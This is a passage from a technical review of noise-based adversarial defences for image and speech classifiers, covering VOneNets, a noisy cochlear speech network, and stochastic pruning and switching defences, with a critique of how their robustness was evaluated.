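| VOneResNet50 with its noise removed after training | on | off | off | plotted, no figure given |
| VOneResNet50 as designed | on | on | on | 51.1% |

The second figure comes from subtraction, since the paper gives only its difference of 30.6 points from the full network. The V1 filters alone therefore add 4.1 points to ResNet50, and noise adds the other 30.6. The two VOneResNet50 figures have standard deviations of about 0.4 points over three training runs, so random variation between runs can't explain the difference.

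The third row is the quenched-noise attack. When Dapello and colleagues describe their additional checks, they again have the noise off during both the attack and inference, which supports reading this run as A(1,0,0).

They report that noise in training accounts for the majority of the gains. The total contribution of the noise is 30.6 points, so that statement sets limits on the two effects:

training effect: more than 15.3 points

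inference effect: less than 15.3 points

These limits put A(1,0,0) above 35.8%. If "the gains" means all 34.7 points by which VOneResNet50 beats ResNet50, the training effect is above 17.3 points and the inference effect is below 13.3. Either way, the network trained with noise kept a large advantage over the one trained without it, even after its noise was switched off.

The noise-free gradient could still be a poor guide for an attack if the loss is flat around the original image. The researchers checked this with the Brendel and Bethge attack, which starts from an image the network already misclassifies and moves along the decision boundary towards the original. A flat region around the original image would hinder this attack less than PGD. Using 500 starting images and the two L∞ budgets, they measured nearly the same accuracies as with PGD. This is good evidence for a real training effect,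 and few papers on noisy defences include such a check.

The inference effect is less certain. The researchers did not report A(1,0,1), the attack from a noise-free copy, so some of the remaining points could come from masking. They also did not report A(0,1,1), so the split between training and inference noise holds for only one order of adding them. Nor did they report clean accuracy for the noise-trained network with its noise off.

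The total benefit of noise also varied with the attack:

| Attack budget | No noise at any stage | Noise at every stage | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| L∞, 1/1020 | 29.7% | 61.9% | 32.2 |
| L∞, 1/255 | 1.1% | 30.3% | 29.2 |
| L2, 0.15 | 43.7% | 65.3% | 21.6 |
| L2, 0.6 | 4.2% | 44.3% | 40.1 |
| L1, 40 | 40.5% | 64.2% | 23.7 |
| L1, 160 | 3.9% | 40.4% | 36.5 |

Under the larger L∞ and L2 attacks, the noise-free network has almost no accuracy left, so nearly all the robustness there depends on noise during training, inference or both. Noise improved accuracy more against the larger L2 attack than against the larger L∞ attack, which fits the expectation that training noise protects better against L2 attacks. The comparison is loose, because the budgets are not matched and the gains include the effect of inference noise.

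### Which parts of the front end matter

The researchers also trained versions of VOneResNet50 with other parts of the front end removed or altered. These versions lost little white-box accuracy compared with the 30.6 points lost without noise. Replacing the complex cells with simple ones lowered it by 4.5 points, and replacing the simple cells with complex ones lowered it by 2.0. Removing the filters for fine stripes lowered it by 3.8 points, and removing those for coarse stripes lowered it by 1.6.

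Drawing the filter settings from uniform distributions within the biological range, instead of the distributions measured in monkeys, made no detectable difference to white-box accuracy, which rose by 0.4 points with a standard deviation of 0.8. The network's protection against attacks therefore did not depend on a detailed match to the monkey data.

The choice of filter settings may matter for other kinds of robustness. The same change lowered accuracy by 1.1 points on images with ordinary corruptions such as blur and fog. *Matching the Neuronal Representations of V1 is Necessary to Improve Robustness* (2023) compares the two kinds of filter settings on corrupted images, using networks without noise. Its title states its conclusion, but that result does not carry over to adversarial attacks.

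The idea that resembling V1 makes a network robust also has a problem. Dapello and colleagues themselves point out that VOneResNet50 predicts the responses of V1 neurons about equally well with and without its noise, yet the two versions differ greatly in robustness.

Noise alone was not enough either. The researchers added the same noise after the first block of an ordinary ResNet50, again in both training and prediction. They averaged accuracy under attack and accuracy on corrupted images. On that measure, the unmodified ResNet50 scored 27.6%, while VOneResNet50 scored about 31% without noise and 45.6% with it. Noise therefore added about 14.5 points behind the V1 filters, but less than half as much behind the ordinary filters.

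Together, the filters and noise gained 18 points over ResNet50, when they would have gained at most about 11 if they had acted independently. The researchers conclude that the V1 features and the noise reinforce each other.

That may be right, but the comparison changed both the filters and whether they could be trained. The V1 filters are fixed, while the first block of ResNet50 is trainable. For a response r, noise with standard deviation √r gives a signal-to-noise ratio of r/√r = √r, so quadrupling the responses doubles the ratio. Only a trainable first block could learn to do this. The researchers rescaled ResNet50's responses to monkey levels before adding the noise, but that would prevent this only if the rescaling kept adjusting as the network trained. Freezing the filters of a trained ResNet50 and then retraining the later layers with noise would separate the two explanations.

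Filtering without added noise can make a network about as robust as a VOneNet. *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks* (2023) compares a VOneNet built on AlexNet, an older classifier, with an AlexNet that blurs its signals before reducing their resolution. The two were about equally robust, and both beat the standard AlexNet. This is consistent with the large effect of noise in VOneResNet50, but a VOneNet's high score alone is weak evidence about which of its parts produced it.

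### Wavelets in place of the visual cortex

*Wavelets Beat Monkeys at Adversarial Robustness* (Su and Kempe, 2022) challenged the size of VOneNet's robustness and the role of biology in it. Su and Kempe built small CIFAR-10 classifiers with three convolutional layers and replaced the first layer with a fixed front end, either VOneNet's or a ScatterNet. A ScatterNet analyses the image with wavelets, which are wave-like patterns of several sizes and orientations, and needs no measurements from monkeys.

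They tried several kinds of noise after each front end. "Neuronal" noise is VOneNet's own. A simpler version has variance equal to the activation, without the rescaling to monkey firing rates. The third, which they call uniform, is Gaussian noise with the same standard deviation at every unit. As a further control, they put noise after fixed random filters.

The attack was PGD with an L∞ budget of 8/255, 20 steps of size 2/255 and ten averaged gradients per step. They also ran AutoAttack, a standard package of four attacks, with gradient averaging. Here are the main results, in per cent, with the clean accuracy that each kind of noise cost:

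| Front end and noise | Clean | Clean accuracy lost to noise | PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VOneNet, none | 64.4 | | 0.9 | 0.0 |
| VOneNet, neuronal | 58.7 | 5.8 | 9.5 | 27.6 |
| VOneNet, variance equal to activation | 63.4 | 1.0 | 0.7 | 10.6 |
| VOneNet, uniform 0.35 | 63.0 | 1.4 | 0.0 | 7.2 |
| Random filters, none | 68.7 | | 2.4 | 0.0 |
| Random filters, neuronal | 68.3 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 11.3 |
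| ScatterNet, none | 76.4 | | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| ScatterNet, variance equal to activation | 58.6 | 17.9 | 4.1 | 22.9 |
| ScatterNet, uniform 0.10 | 56.3 | 20.2 | 20.7 | 39.8 |
| ScatterNet, uniform 0.15 | 50.8 | 25.6 | 24.0 | 41.4 |
| ScatterNet, uniform 0.35 | 36.0 | 40.4 | 23.0 | 33.5 |
| Adversarial training | 58.1 | | 31.5 | 26.2 |

Under PGD, the VOneNet front end with its own noise had an accuracy of 9.5%, no better than guessing among the ten classes. ScatterNet with uniform noise reached 24%, which was lower than the 31.5% for adversarial training.

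Su and Kempe attribute VOneNet's more favourable original results to weak attacks, at a sixteenth of the standard magnitude. The two original L∞ budgets were 1/1020 and 1/255, and the smaller matches that description if the standard is 4/255. Su and Kempe's own budget, 8/255, was 32 times the smaller and 8 times the larger. Their criticism is fair, though the 2020 experiments had already shown VOneResNet50 near chance at 4/255.

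The small budgets particularly affect the comparison with adversarial training. In 2020, an adversarially trained ResNet50 averaged 52.3% accuracy over the six attacks, and VOneResNet50 averaged 51.1%. Their clean accuracies were 62.4% and 71.7%, so the attacks lowered accuracy by 10 points for the adversarially trained network and by more than 20 for VOneResNet50. Larger budgets would have made the difference between the two much clearer.

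#### What the wavelet result says about the cause

The ScatterNet results show that a network with noise can become fairly robust without imitating the visual cortex. Without noise, the fixed wavelet filters give no protection at this budget, since PGD reduced the noise-free ScatterNet's accuracy to 0.04%. The robustness comes from some combination of filters and noise, as in VOneNet.

Su and Kempe's results do not show whether the noise works in training or at prediction, because they switched it on at every stage or off at every stage, measuring only A(1,1,1) and A(0,0,0). For ScatterNet with uniform noise of 0.15, the total gain was 24 points. A quenched-noise attack on the same trained network would have split that gain between training and prediction, with little extra work.

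Su and Kempe also draw a conclusion about the form of the noise that their results don't support. Uniform noise failed behind the VOneNet front end, and so did noise without the rescaling, so they conclude that both the rescaling and the link between noise and activation seem indispensable there. But the kinds of noise they compared had very different strengths. With the settings they give, the neuronal noise for a unit with activation z has this standard deviation:

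√(0.35z + 0.07) / 0.35

The neuronal noise is 0.76 at z = 0 and rises with the activation. The alternatives that failed were all much weaker. The strongest uniform noise tried with VOneNet was 0.35, less than half of the neuronal noise at its weakest. At z = 1, the version without rescaling has noise of 1.0, compared with 1.85 for the neuronal noise.

The clean accuracies suggest the same problem. Uniform noise of 0.35 lowered the VOneNet version's clean accuracy by only 1.4 points but ScatterNet's by 40, so the same noise level is evidently mild in one network and severe in the other. The random filters have this problem too, because neuronal noise lowered their clean accuracy by only 0.4 points. Their failure under PGD therefore doesn't show that stronger noise behind them would fail.

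Noise strength is unlikely to be the whole explanation. With ScatterNet, noise with a variance equal to the activation lowered clean accuracy by 17.9 points and gave 4.1% accuracy under PGD, while uniform noise of 0.10 lowered clean accuracy by 20.2 points and gave 20.7% under PGD. The form of the noise seems to matter for ScatterNet. A fair test for VOneNet would first match the overall strength of the noise types being compared. Dapello and colleagues attempted this in a 2021 geometric analysis by setting the size of Gaussian noise from the front end's average response.

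#### Why the AutoAttack column is misleading

AutoAttack counts an image as safe only if it survives all four of its attacks, so a network's accuracy under AutoAttack should normally be no higher than under PGD. The adversarially trained network fits this pattern, with 26.2% under AutoAttack and 31.5% under PGD. But every noisy network in the table scores higher under AutoAttack, and the best ScatterNet scores 41.4% against 24.0% under PGD. AutoAttack evidently missed many perturbations that plain PGD found.

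For these networks, the PGD figures are better upper bounds on robustness than the AutoAttack figures, which Su and Kempe present as their check for genuine robustness. VOneNet with neuronal noise and most of the noisy ScatterNets beat adversarial training under AutoAttack, but none of them does under PGD.

AutoAttack can greatly overestimate the robustness of a randomised network. *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* (Boytsov, 2025) describes a randomised ensemble with 90.8% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under the full AutoAttack, but only 18.2% under an attack adapted to the defence, with the same L∞ budget of 8/255. The ensemble has a different design from ScatterNet, so this 73-point gap can't be used to estimate the gap for ScatterNet. Still, 24% may not be the lowest accuracy an attacker could reach against the best noisy ScatterNet.

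### VOneNets since 2025

The most direct recent attempt to re-evaluate VOneNets produced no accuracy figures for them. In *Alignment and Adversarial Robustness*, presented in October 2025 and published in January 2026, Hoak, Li and McDaniel tested 144 vision models with AutoAttack. They had to drop all seven VOneNets because AutoAttack would not run on them, which they attribute to altered or masked gradients. They suggest that earlier work may have overestimated VOneNet's robustness.

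That suspicion is reasonable given the history of noisy defences, but a failure to run is not evidence of low robustness. The software could be the cause as easily as the network, and Su and Kempe had run AutoAttack on networks with the VOneNet front end. The 2020 checks are also evidence against severe masking, at least for the noise-free network under the small L∞ budgets.

Hoak and colleagues provide evidence on the idea that inspired VOneNet, that networks more similar to the brain are more robust. Across their 144 models, average similarity to recordings from several visual areas of the brain explained at most 9% of the variation in robust accuracy, compared with 72% in the original 30 networks (a correlation of 0.85). The original measure used only V1, but the newer result suggests that similarity to the brain in general is a poor guide to robustness.

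Since 2025, no one appears to have published VOneResNet50's accuracy under a stronger attack. The evidence for the effect of training with noise is still the 2020 run with the noise switched off, in which attacks could change each pixel value by at most one brightness level (L∞ norm).

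## The speech network with a noisy cochlear stage

The run with VOneResNet50's noise switched off covered one kind of network, one task and very small budgets. In 2021, Dapello and colleagues made the same comparison on a network that recognises spoken words. They also measured how noise affects the network's internal responses to clean and attacked inputs, which can't be inferred from accuracy.

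The researchers had no strong reason to expect the result to carry over to speech networks, because these usually train on recordings with background sounds mixed in, which is already a form of training noise.

### From waveform to word

The network, StochCochResNet50, takes a two-second clip as a waveform of 40,000 numbers and predicts which of 793 words is spoken in the middle of the clip.

The first stage is a fixed model of the inner ear. Its 211 filters split the sound into frequency bands between 50 Hz and 10 kHz. In each band, the stage tracks the envelope, the slowly changing strength of the sound. It then raises the envelope to the power 0.3, which reduces the difference between loud and quiet sounds. The result is a cochleagram, a grid of 211 bands by 390 time points, or 82,290 numbers.

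The network then adds independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every number in the grid. The main version uses σ = 0.125, which is nearly as large as the average cochleagram value of about 0.139. A standard ResNet50 processes the noisy grid as if it were an image.

Unlike VOneNet, this design keeps ResNet50's trainable first layer, but puts it after the noise. Training therefore can't weaken the noise's effect by amplifying the signal before the noise is added. That could have happened in the 2020 experiments that added noise after the first block of an ordinary ResNet50.

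The researchers trained two networks for comparison. CochResNet50 is the same design with σ = 0. ATCochResNet50 also has no noise, but it was trained adversarially with up to five PGD steps at an L∞ budget of 0.001. Adversarial training took about 114 hours on eight graphics processors, and each of the other networks took about 18.

All of these networks were trained on speech mixed with background sound, at about a third to three times the amplitude of the speech, so "no noise" means no noise inside the network. *Comparative Study on Noise-Augmented Training and its Effect on Adversarial Robustness* tests whether training with background sound protects speech recognisers. It attacks four designs, each trained under three conditions: with background noise, speed changes and reverberation; with speed changes alone; and with none of these.

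The attacker changes the waveform. The researchers scaled every clip to a root-mean-square amplitude of 0.1, so an L∞ budget of 0.001 limits the perturbation to 1% of that amplitude (−40 decibels). They acknowledge that people can often hear successful audio attacks.

Because of the compression, such a perturbation changes the cochleagram most in the quiet parts of the sound. A cochleagram value of 0.139 corresponds to an envelope of about 0.0014. If the attack raises that envelope to 0.0024, the cochleagram value rises by about 0.025, a fifth of the noise's standard deviation. The same increase in a loud band, from 0.1 to 0.101, raises the value by only 0.0015. The noise easily hides any one of these shifts, but an attack can make thousands of them at once, all in directions that worsen the network's performance.

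### Accuracy with the noise on and off

The researchers attacked each network with 32 steps of PGD. When the noise was on, they averaged eight gradients at every step. They plotted the resulting accuracies without printing the values, so only the order is certain:

| Network | Noise in training | Noise in attack | Noise in scoring | Rank under L∞ attack | Rank under L2 attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
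| ATCochResNet50 | off | off | off | 1, by a small margin | 1 |
| StochCochResNet50 as designed | on | on | on | 2 | 2 |
| StochCochResNet50 with its noise removed | on | off | off | 3 | 3 |
| CochResNet50 | off | off | off | 4 | 4 |

The L∞ ranks are for a budget of 0.001. Dapello and colleagues label the second condition as having noise in "training + attack", but they state in the caption that the noise was also on during testing. The three conditions without adversarial training are therefore A(1,1,1), A(1,0,0) and A(0,0,0). Both the training effect and the inference effect are positive at this budget.

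The noisy network comes impressively close to the adversarially trained one, but the comparison slightly favours the noisy network because the researchers chose σ = 0.125 for giving the highest accuracy at the same budget of 0.001. ATCochResNet50 also had an advantage because it trained on attacks of that size.

Adversarial training remained more robust under L2 attacks, although it had used only L∞ attacks. Gaussian noise should protect better against L2 attacks when the attacker changes the same values that carry the noise. Here, however, the noise is on the cochleagram and the attack is on the waveform. The compression between them makes the quiet parts much more sensitive, and noise of equal size on every cochleagram value does not correct for that.

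The researchers searched over step counts and step sizes with an L∞ budget of 0.001 and an L2 budget of 0.1. For scale, a perturbation that uses the whole L∞ budget on all 40,000 samples has an L2 norm of 0.2. At the strongest settings, StochCochResNet50 was still more robust with its noise on than off, and it was more robust than CochResNet50 in both cases. One PGD step did more damage than a random perturbation, and many steps did more than one, so the gradients were informative. Averaging more than eight gradients per step did not strengthen the attack.

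Each accuracy in these checks comes from sets of 100 clips, so one clip changes a set's accuracy by one percentage point. A drop as small as the one the strongest setting produced on VOneResNet50 would be hard to see in the speech results.

The error bars show the variation across five sets of clips, but not across training runs, which matters mostly for the training effect.

### Are there two defences?

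Dapello and colleagues attribute the robustness gain that remains with the noise off to changes that noisy training made in the later layers, not to gradient masking. They take the further gain with the noise on as a sign that noise at prediction provides a second defence.

The argument for a training effect rules out random gradients, but a saturated loss could still have protected some clips. More steps did more damage, but this is only partial evidence against saturation because it describes the average. If the loss were saturated on a fifth of the clips, those clips would still be classified correctly after any number of steps, while accuracy on the others kept falling. Every attack on the speech network was a version of FGSM or PGD, so the Brendel and Bethge attack, which had supported the result for VOneResNet50, would have been a useful check.

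This noise could also plausibly change the weights. The first layer of a standard ResNet50 computes weighted sums over patches of 7 × 7 values. If all 49 weights are 1, a rise of 0.1 across the patch adds 4.9 to the sum, while independent noise of 0.125 per value adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.125 × √49, or about 0.9. If the weights alternate between +1 and −1, the noise in the sum is just as large, but the effect of the rise almost cancels out.

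Training with noise should therefore favour smooth filters. These also cancel any attack pattern that changes sign from one cochleagram value to the next, even after the noise is switched off. The researchers did not examine the filters, so this mechanism is a guess.

The same calculation suggests that switching the noise off did not disturb the network much. If the signal and noise in a smooth filter have standard deviations of 4.9 and 0.9, removing the noise lowers the total standard deviation by less than 2%, so the statistics that batch normalisation recorded during training remain nearly correct. The mismatch would be larger for filters that respond to fine detail.

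The evidence that noise at prediction adds a second defence is weaker. Random guessing can't explain the gain, because a guess among 793 words is right only 0.13% of the time. But when an attack pushes a clip just past a decision boundary, noise can sometimes restore the correct answer, as it did for the linear classifier.

Masking could also account for some of the gain. The result with more than eight gradients is evidence against masking by random gradients, but the direct test is A(1,0,1), the attack from a noise-free copy. The researchers had already computed perturbations without noise and needed only to score them with the noise on, but they did not report that result. They also did not report what happens when noise is added to CochResNet50 after training.

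### Clouds of responses

To examine the cause more directly, the researchers treated a layer's response to each input as a point whose N coordinates are the activities of the layer's N units. A set of related inputs gives a cloud of points, which the paper calls a manifold.

The analysis used two kinds of cloud. A class cloud contains the responses to 50 speakers saying the same word. An exemplar cloud contains many responses that vary because of attacks, internal noise or both, all to the same clip.

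Capacity measures how easily a linear classifier can separate the clouds. It is the largest number of clouds per unit, P/N, that a flat boundary can usually split by label when each cloud gets one of two labels at random. If every cloud is a single point, the capacity is 2, so a layer with 5,000 units can split 10,000 clouds this way. If each cloud consists of 50 points with no structure, it is as hard to classify as 50 separate points. The capacity is then 2/50, or 0.04, and the same layer can split only 200 clouds.

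The capacity depends on the size and shape of the clouds. For round clouds in random positions, with radius R relative to their distance from the common centre, and D dimensions, the formula is:

1/α = average of [ max(0, t + R√D) ]² / (1 + R²)

Here α is the capacity and t is a standard normal variable. When R is 0, the average is ½ and the capacity is 2. When R is 1, the capacity is 0.20 for 9-dimensional clouds and 0.077 for 25-dimensional clouds. The researchers call R√D the width of the cloud. Capacity also falls if the clouds' centres are correlated, because the clouds then lie in similar directions.

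Attacks made the class clouds wider and their centres more correlated in both the speech and ImageNet networks, but less so in the more robust networks. Across four ImageNet networks and three attack strengths, the capacity of the class clouds in the last layer before the scores had a correlation of 0.89 with accuracy. This confirms that capacity is a relevant measure, but also means that the class clouds add little information beyond the accuracy figures.

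### The noise-trained network without its noise

The exemplar clouds are more informative. The researchers took 100 clips and made 50 attacked versions of each, using one FGSM step from a random starting point. They chose FGSM over PGD because, in their tests on images, PGD often ended at the same perturbation from different starting points, particularly in adversarially trained networks.

With its noise off, StochCochResNet50 produced clouds similar in capacity to those of ATCochResNet50. Small changes to the waveform led to small changes in the later layers. This supports the idea that training with noise flattens the function the network computes, much as adversarial training does.

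Measuring capacity in the layer before the final scores also helps with checking for saturation. Scaling up the final scores can stop PGD without changing that layer. Multiplying the layer's activations by a constant wouldn't raise its capacity either, since the width is relative. A high capacity there is therefore evidence of a real change in the representation.

FGSM would fail if the loss were saturated, which could make the clouds too small. The researchers therefore repeated the analysis with random perturbations as large as the budget allowed, the same for every network. The noise-trained network with its noise switched off and the adversarially trained network again had similarly high capacities in the last layer before the scores.

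However, a network can be stable under typical perturbations and still have a direction in which a small change is very harmful. Random perturbations resemble the noise used in noise training, and training on random noise gave almost no protection in Goodfellow and colleagues' MNIST experiment. The geometry therefore supports a training effect but does not show that it holds against the worst perturbation in the budget.

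The ImageNet results don't settle whether this resemblance is general. At an L∞ budget of 8/255, the width of the exemplar clouds stayed roughly constant from layer to layer in the adversarially trained ResNet50, but grew in both the ordinary ResNet50 and VOneResNet50, which had its noise on. The researchers included a version with no noise at any stage, but did not report the geometry of the noise-trained VOneResNet50 with its noise switched off.

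### How noise can hide an attack

In the late layers of StochCochResNet50, the capacity of the exemplar clouds was much lower with the noise on than with it off. Under random perturbations, the capacity with the noise on was even lower than in the undefended CochResNet50. By this measure, the network appears to be most disturbed with its noise on, although that is when it is most robust.

This happens because the noise also spreads out the responses to a clean clip. Without noise, a clean clip gives a single point, with a capacity of 2, but with noise it gives a cloud whose capacity is 0.097 just after the noise and 0.81 in the last layer before the scores. When Dapello and colleagues divided the capacity of the attacked clouds by that of the clean ones, the ratio stayed stable as the attacks grew stronger. VOneResNet50 showed the same stability under small attacks. The researchers propose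 that a small attack moves the response to a point that the noise alone could have moved it to.

A stable ratio is weak evidence for this, because adding a small spread to a wide cloud barely widens it. Independent spreads combine as the square root of the sum of their squares, so an attack with a fifth of the noise's spread makes the cloud only 2% wider. An attack could also shift the whole cloud towards the wrong word without changing its width.

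The researchers therefore tested directly whether the clean and attacked clouds overlap. They trained a linear support vector machine, a classifier that finds the flat boundary with the widest gap, to tell noisy responses to a clean clip from noisy responses to attacked versions of the same clip. They used 80% of the responses for training and measured the classifier's error on the rest, then divided that error by 50%, the error rate of guessing, so 1 means complete overlap and 0 means none.

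For StochCochResNet50, they did this for ten clips with 5,000 samples each. As the attacks grew stronger, the overlap shrank and the networks became less accurate. They found the same pattern in VOneResNet50 and in a small VOneNet trained on CIFAR-10.

Overlap of this kind can give protection that doesn't depend on gradients, because the later layers receive only the noisy values. If even the best possible classifier has a normalised error of 0.9, the chance of any particular answer can differ by at most 10 percentage points between the clean and attacked inputs. If the network recognises a clean clip on 95% of noise draws, it must therefore recognise the attacked clip on at least 85%. This limit holds for that perturbation however well the attacker averages gradients.

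The measured overlaps don't provide such a guarantee, because the support vector machine may not be the best possible classifier. The researchers also compressed its input, using a random projection to reduce the 82,290 noisy cochleagram values to 5,000. With equal, independent noise on every value, this leaves the noise in each dimension unchanged but shrinks the distance between the clouds to about a quarter of its original size. Two clouds whose centres are eight standard deviations apart would be almost perfectly separable in the full layer. After the projection they would be about two standard deviations apart, and the best linear classifier would misclassify 16% of samples, giving an apparent overlap of 0.32.

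The attacks were weak as well. For the geometric analysis, the researchers used FGSM with a single gradient sample, and they note that they did not aim for the worst case. A single noisy gradient has more wrong signs than an average of several, so the attacked cloud probably lies closer to the clean one than it would under a strong attack. Both choices make the overlap look larger than it would under a stronger attack with the same budget.

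### Why there is a best noise level

If overlap protects the network, more noise should protect it more, but more noise also makes the clouds for different words overlap, until the network can't tell the words apart.

An invented network shows how these effects compete. Suppose that an attack shifts the noisy layer by a distance of 0.1, and that clean accuracy falls as the noise grows. For Gaussian noise, the greatest possible loss of accuracy from the shift follows from the overlap of two normal distributions 0.1 apart:

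| Noise σ | Clean accuracy with noise | Greatest loss from the attack | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 90% | 68 points | 22% |
| 0.10 | 80% | 38 points | 42% |
| 0.20 | 70% | 20 points | 50% |
| 0.40 | 40% | 10 points | 30% |

The guarantee is highest at an intermediate noise level. Inference noise is useful only with training noise, because a network that can only guess when its noise is on has no accuracy for the overlap to preserve.

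The researchers trained versions of StochCochResNet50 with σ at 0, 0.03125, 0.0625, 0.125, 0.25 and 0.5. Accuracy under attack peaked at 0.125, both at a budget of 0.001 and on average over all the budgets they tried. The nonzero levels double at each step, so the true optimum could lie well to either side of 0.125. Accuracy rose and fell steadily across separately trained networks, which makes it less likely that one lucky training run produced the whole gain from noise.

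The noise level changed in training and at prediction together, so the peak does not show which effect is responsible. Stronger noise might keep improving the weights after it starts to do harm at prediction, or the reverse. Repeating the quenched-noise attack on all six networks would show where the training effect peaks. Another experiment could train the networks at one noise level and predict at another.

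On CIFAR-10, the researchers varied Gaussian noise from 0.01 to 10 in the small VOneNet, whose average activation was 0.42. Each attack step used the average of 64 gradients. As the noise grew, clean accuracy fell, while accuracy under attack rose and then fell.

When the noise variance was proportional to the activation, accuracy under attack instead rose and then levelled off, without falling at the highest noise levels the researchers tested. They link this to the noise depending on each unit's activity, whereas Gaussian noise is equally strong everywhere. An inactive unit stays inactive under proportional noise, so some of the pattern of activity survives even when the noise is strong.

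At a typical noise level, the form of the noise mattered much less. The researchers built a version of VOneResNet50 with Gaussian noise of the same size at every unit, equal to the front end's average response, and it was only marginally less robust than the original under L∞ attacks. This counts against Su and Kempe's conclusion that noise behind the VOneNet front end has to depend on the activation, and supports the explanation that their uniform noise was too weak. But the two experiments used different datasets and budgets.

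The Gaussian VOneResNet50 had a signal-to-noise ratio of about 1, and the best speech network had a ratio of 1.11. A ratio near 1 may be a useful starting point for choosing a noise level, but the researchers set the VOneResNet50's ratio by design and did not search for the best value.

### The same geometry with less protection

The overlap account doesn't explain why noise works better behind some filters than others. The researchers also analysed the ordinary ResNet50 with noise after its first block, and the normalised capacity of its exemplar clouds followed the same pattern as in the VOneNets. Yet in the 2020 experiments, the noise had helped this network less than half as much as it helped the VOneNets.

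Dapello and colleagues leave the role of the filters to future work. The front ends may turn the same change in the image into output shifts of different sizes. An attack that shifts the output by half a standard deviation of the noise can lower accuracy by at most 20 percentage points, while a shift of two standard deviations raises that limit to 68. Measuring these shifts in the full noisy layer, with the same strong attack on each network, would test whether the overlap between clean and attacked outputs accounts for the difference between the networks.

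## Defences whose noise acts mainly at prediction

VOneResNet50 and StochCochResNet50 were both trained with noise, and both kept part of their advantage when Dapello and colleagues switched it off. Many other defences use noise mainly to protect a network while it makes predictions. Stochastic activation pruning, which Dhillon and colleagues proposed in 2018, is the purest case because it adds randomness to a network that has already been trained. It leaves the weights unchanged, so any gain must come from noise at prediction or from a masked gradient.

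### Pruning a finished network

As Wang and colleagues describe it, the method randomly drops some of a layer's outputs on every run, with a probability that depends on their size, and scales up the rest to compensate. For example, a unit with an output of 2 that is kept on 80% of runs could pass on 2.5 when kept and 0 when dropped, which averages 2. The next layer computes weighted sums of these outputs, so its average input also stays the same.

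This keeps clean accuracy high, but it also helps the attacker. If the average signal is close to that of the unpruned network, the average gradient should be too, and the unpruned network is undefended. Dhillon and colleagues claimed robustness to white-box attacks, but Athalye and colleagues reduced the defended network's accuracy to 0% in the same year by averaging gradients.

### The fixed-randomness comparison

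In 2019, Wang and colleagues used CIFAR-10 to compare pruning with three other random defences: dropout that stays on at prediction, Gaussian noise before every convolution, and their own switching network, which sends each input along a random path. They used four attacks, which were FGSM, PGD, the Carlini–Wagner attack, and PGD with the Carlini–Wagner loss (CW-PGD). They ran each attack with one gradient per step, ten averaged gradients per step, and "fixed randomness".

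The results below are for one gradient per step, in per cent. The last column gives the meaning of "fixed randomness" for each defence.

| Defence | Clean accuracy | PGD success, mean over several budgets | PGD success at 8/255 | CW-PGD success at 8/255 | "Fixed randomness" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.2 | 70.8 | | | |
| Activation pruning | 79.2 | 70.6 | 100 | 100 | No pruning |
| Dropout, rate 0.1 | 79.1 | 70.4 | 100 | 100 | No dropout |
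| Dropout, rate 0.7 | 76.0 | 67.4 | 100 | 100 | No dropout |
| Gaussian noise | 78.0 | 60.1 | 100 | 100 | No noise |
| Switching, 30 × 30 channels | 78.7 | 30.3 | 51.1 | 54.5 | One of 900 paths, kept throughout |

Averaging ten gradients raised the success rates only slightly for every defence. Fixed randomness did about as well as averaging against pruning, dropout and Gaussian noise, but worse than the ordinary attack against switching. Wang and colleagues plotted these rates but did not give the numbers. Ordinary PGD already succeeded every time at 8/255 against the defences other than switching, so the comparison is informative only at smaller budgets. The similar results at those budgets suggest that averaging already recovered most of what the noise hid.

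The attacks succeeded 51.1% of the time, but robust accuracy in the usual sense is probably lower than 48.9% because all the attacks were targeted. The attacker chose a particular wrong label, and an attack counted as a success only if the network gave that label. If the network gave a different wrong label, the attack counted as a failure.

The attack's step size may also have favoured the switching network. PGD ran for 100 steps of size 0.1. If the step size is on the same scale as the budget of 8/255 (0.031), one step is longer than a pixel's whole allowed range of 0.063. Each step would then push every pixel to one edge of its range and erase the effect of the earlier steps.

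A deterministic network gives a consistent gradient, so an attack with such large steps can still succeed. Against a switching network, the final image would reflect only the last path drawn, or the last ten if the attack averages gradients. Smaller steps would combine gradients from many paths even without explicit averaging.

Attacks succeeded less often as the number of paths grew. In a separate test with five channels per block, CW-PGD at 8/255 succeeded 85.5% of the time against one block (5 paths), 81.2% against two (25 paths) and 65.9% against three (125 paths). The attack may have failed because no single perturbation fools most of the paths, or because it sampled too few of them. An attacker can test this on the smallest network with little computation, since computing the exact average over its five paths takes only five gradients per step.

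Wang and colleagues also rank defences by a "defence efficiency score", the gain in failed attacks divided by the loss of clean accuracy. Under PGD on CIFAR-10, switching scores 35.4, adversarial training 7.4 and Gaussian noise 6.2. The score is a poor guide if gradient masking is possible, because a defence that only obscures the attacker's gradient needn't reduce clean accuracy, and would score very well until someone found a better attack.

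### Noise on the input of an ordinary network

In *Analysis of Random Perturbations for Robust Convolutional Neural Networks*, Dziedzic and Krishnan examined why noise at prediction appears to work so well against some attacks. They first tested an ordinary CIFAR-10 network with 93.6% clean accuracy. Attacks tuned to find the smallest perturbation that changes the label reduced its accuracy to 0%, and adding suitable noise to the attacked images brought it back to about 85%.

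Rounding the colours or compressing the image restored about as much accuracy as adding Gaussian noise, even though neither is random, so randomness did not explain the recovery. The size of the disturbance mattered much more than its type. An attack that looks for the smallest perturbation leaves the image barely across a decision boundary, so almost any small change can move it back.

An attacker can counter the noise by pushing the image further past the decision boundary. Noise can restore the label only if it is strong enough to undo the attack and weak enough to leave the image recognisable. As the perturbation grows, the range of noise levels that meets both conditions shrinks and eventually disappears. Dziedzic and Krishnan found that perturbations large enough to eliminate this range were still invisible to people.

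In a further test, the attacker knew about the noise and ran 100 steps of the Carlini–Wagner attack on 100 images, against a network with uniform noise on its input. Accuracy fell to 0% when the defence took the most common label over many noise draws and the attacker optimised over the same number of draws. With a single noise draw, at least about 40% of the images kept their correct label.

Dziedzic and Krishnan attribute the 40% to an attacker who had not fully optimised against the noise, but chance could produce the same figure. If a perturbation fools the network on 60% of draws, a defence that uses one draw is right 40% of the time, while a majority vote over 128 draws is right only about 1% of the time. An attack that minimises the size of the perturbation will tend to fool only a bare majority of draws. The 40% may therefore be mostly due to luck in the final draw, and a slightly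 larger perturbation would reduce it.

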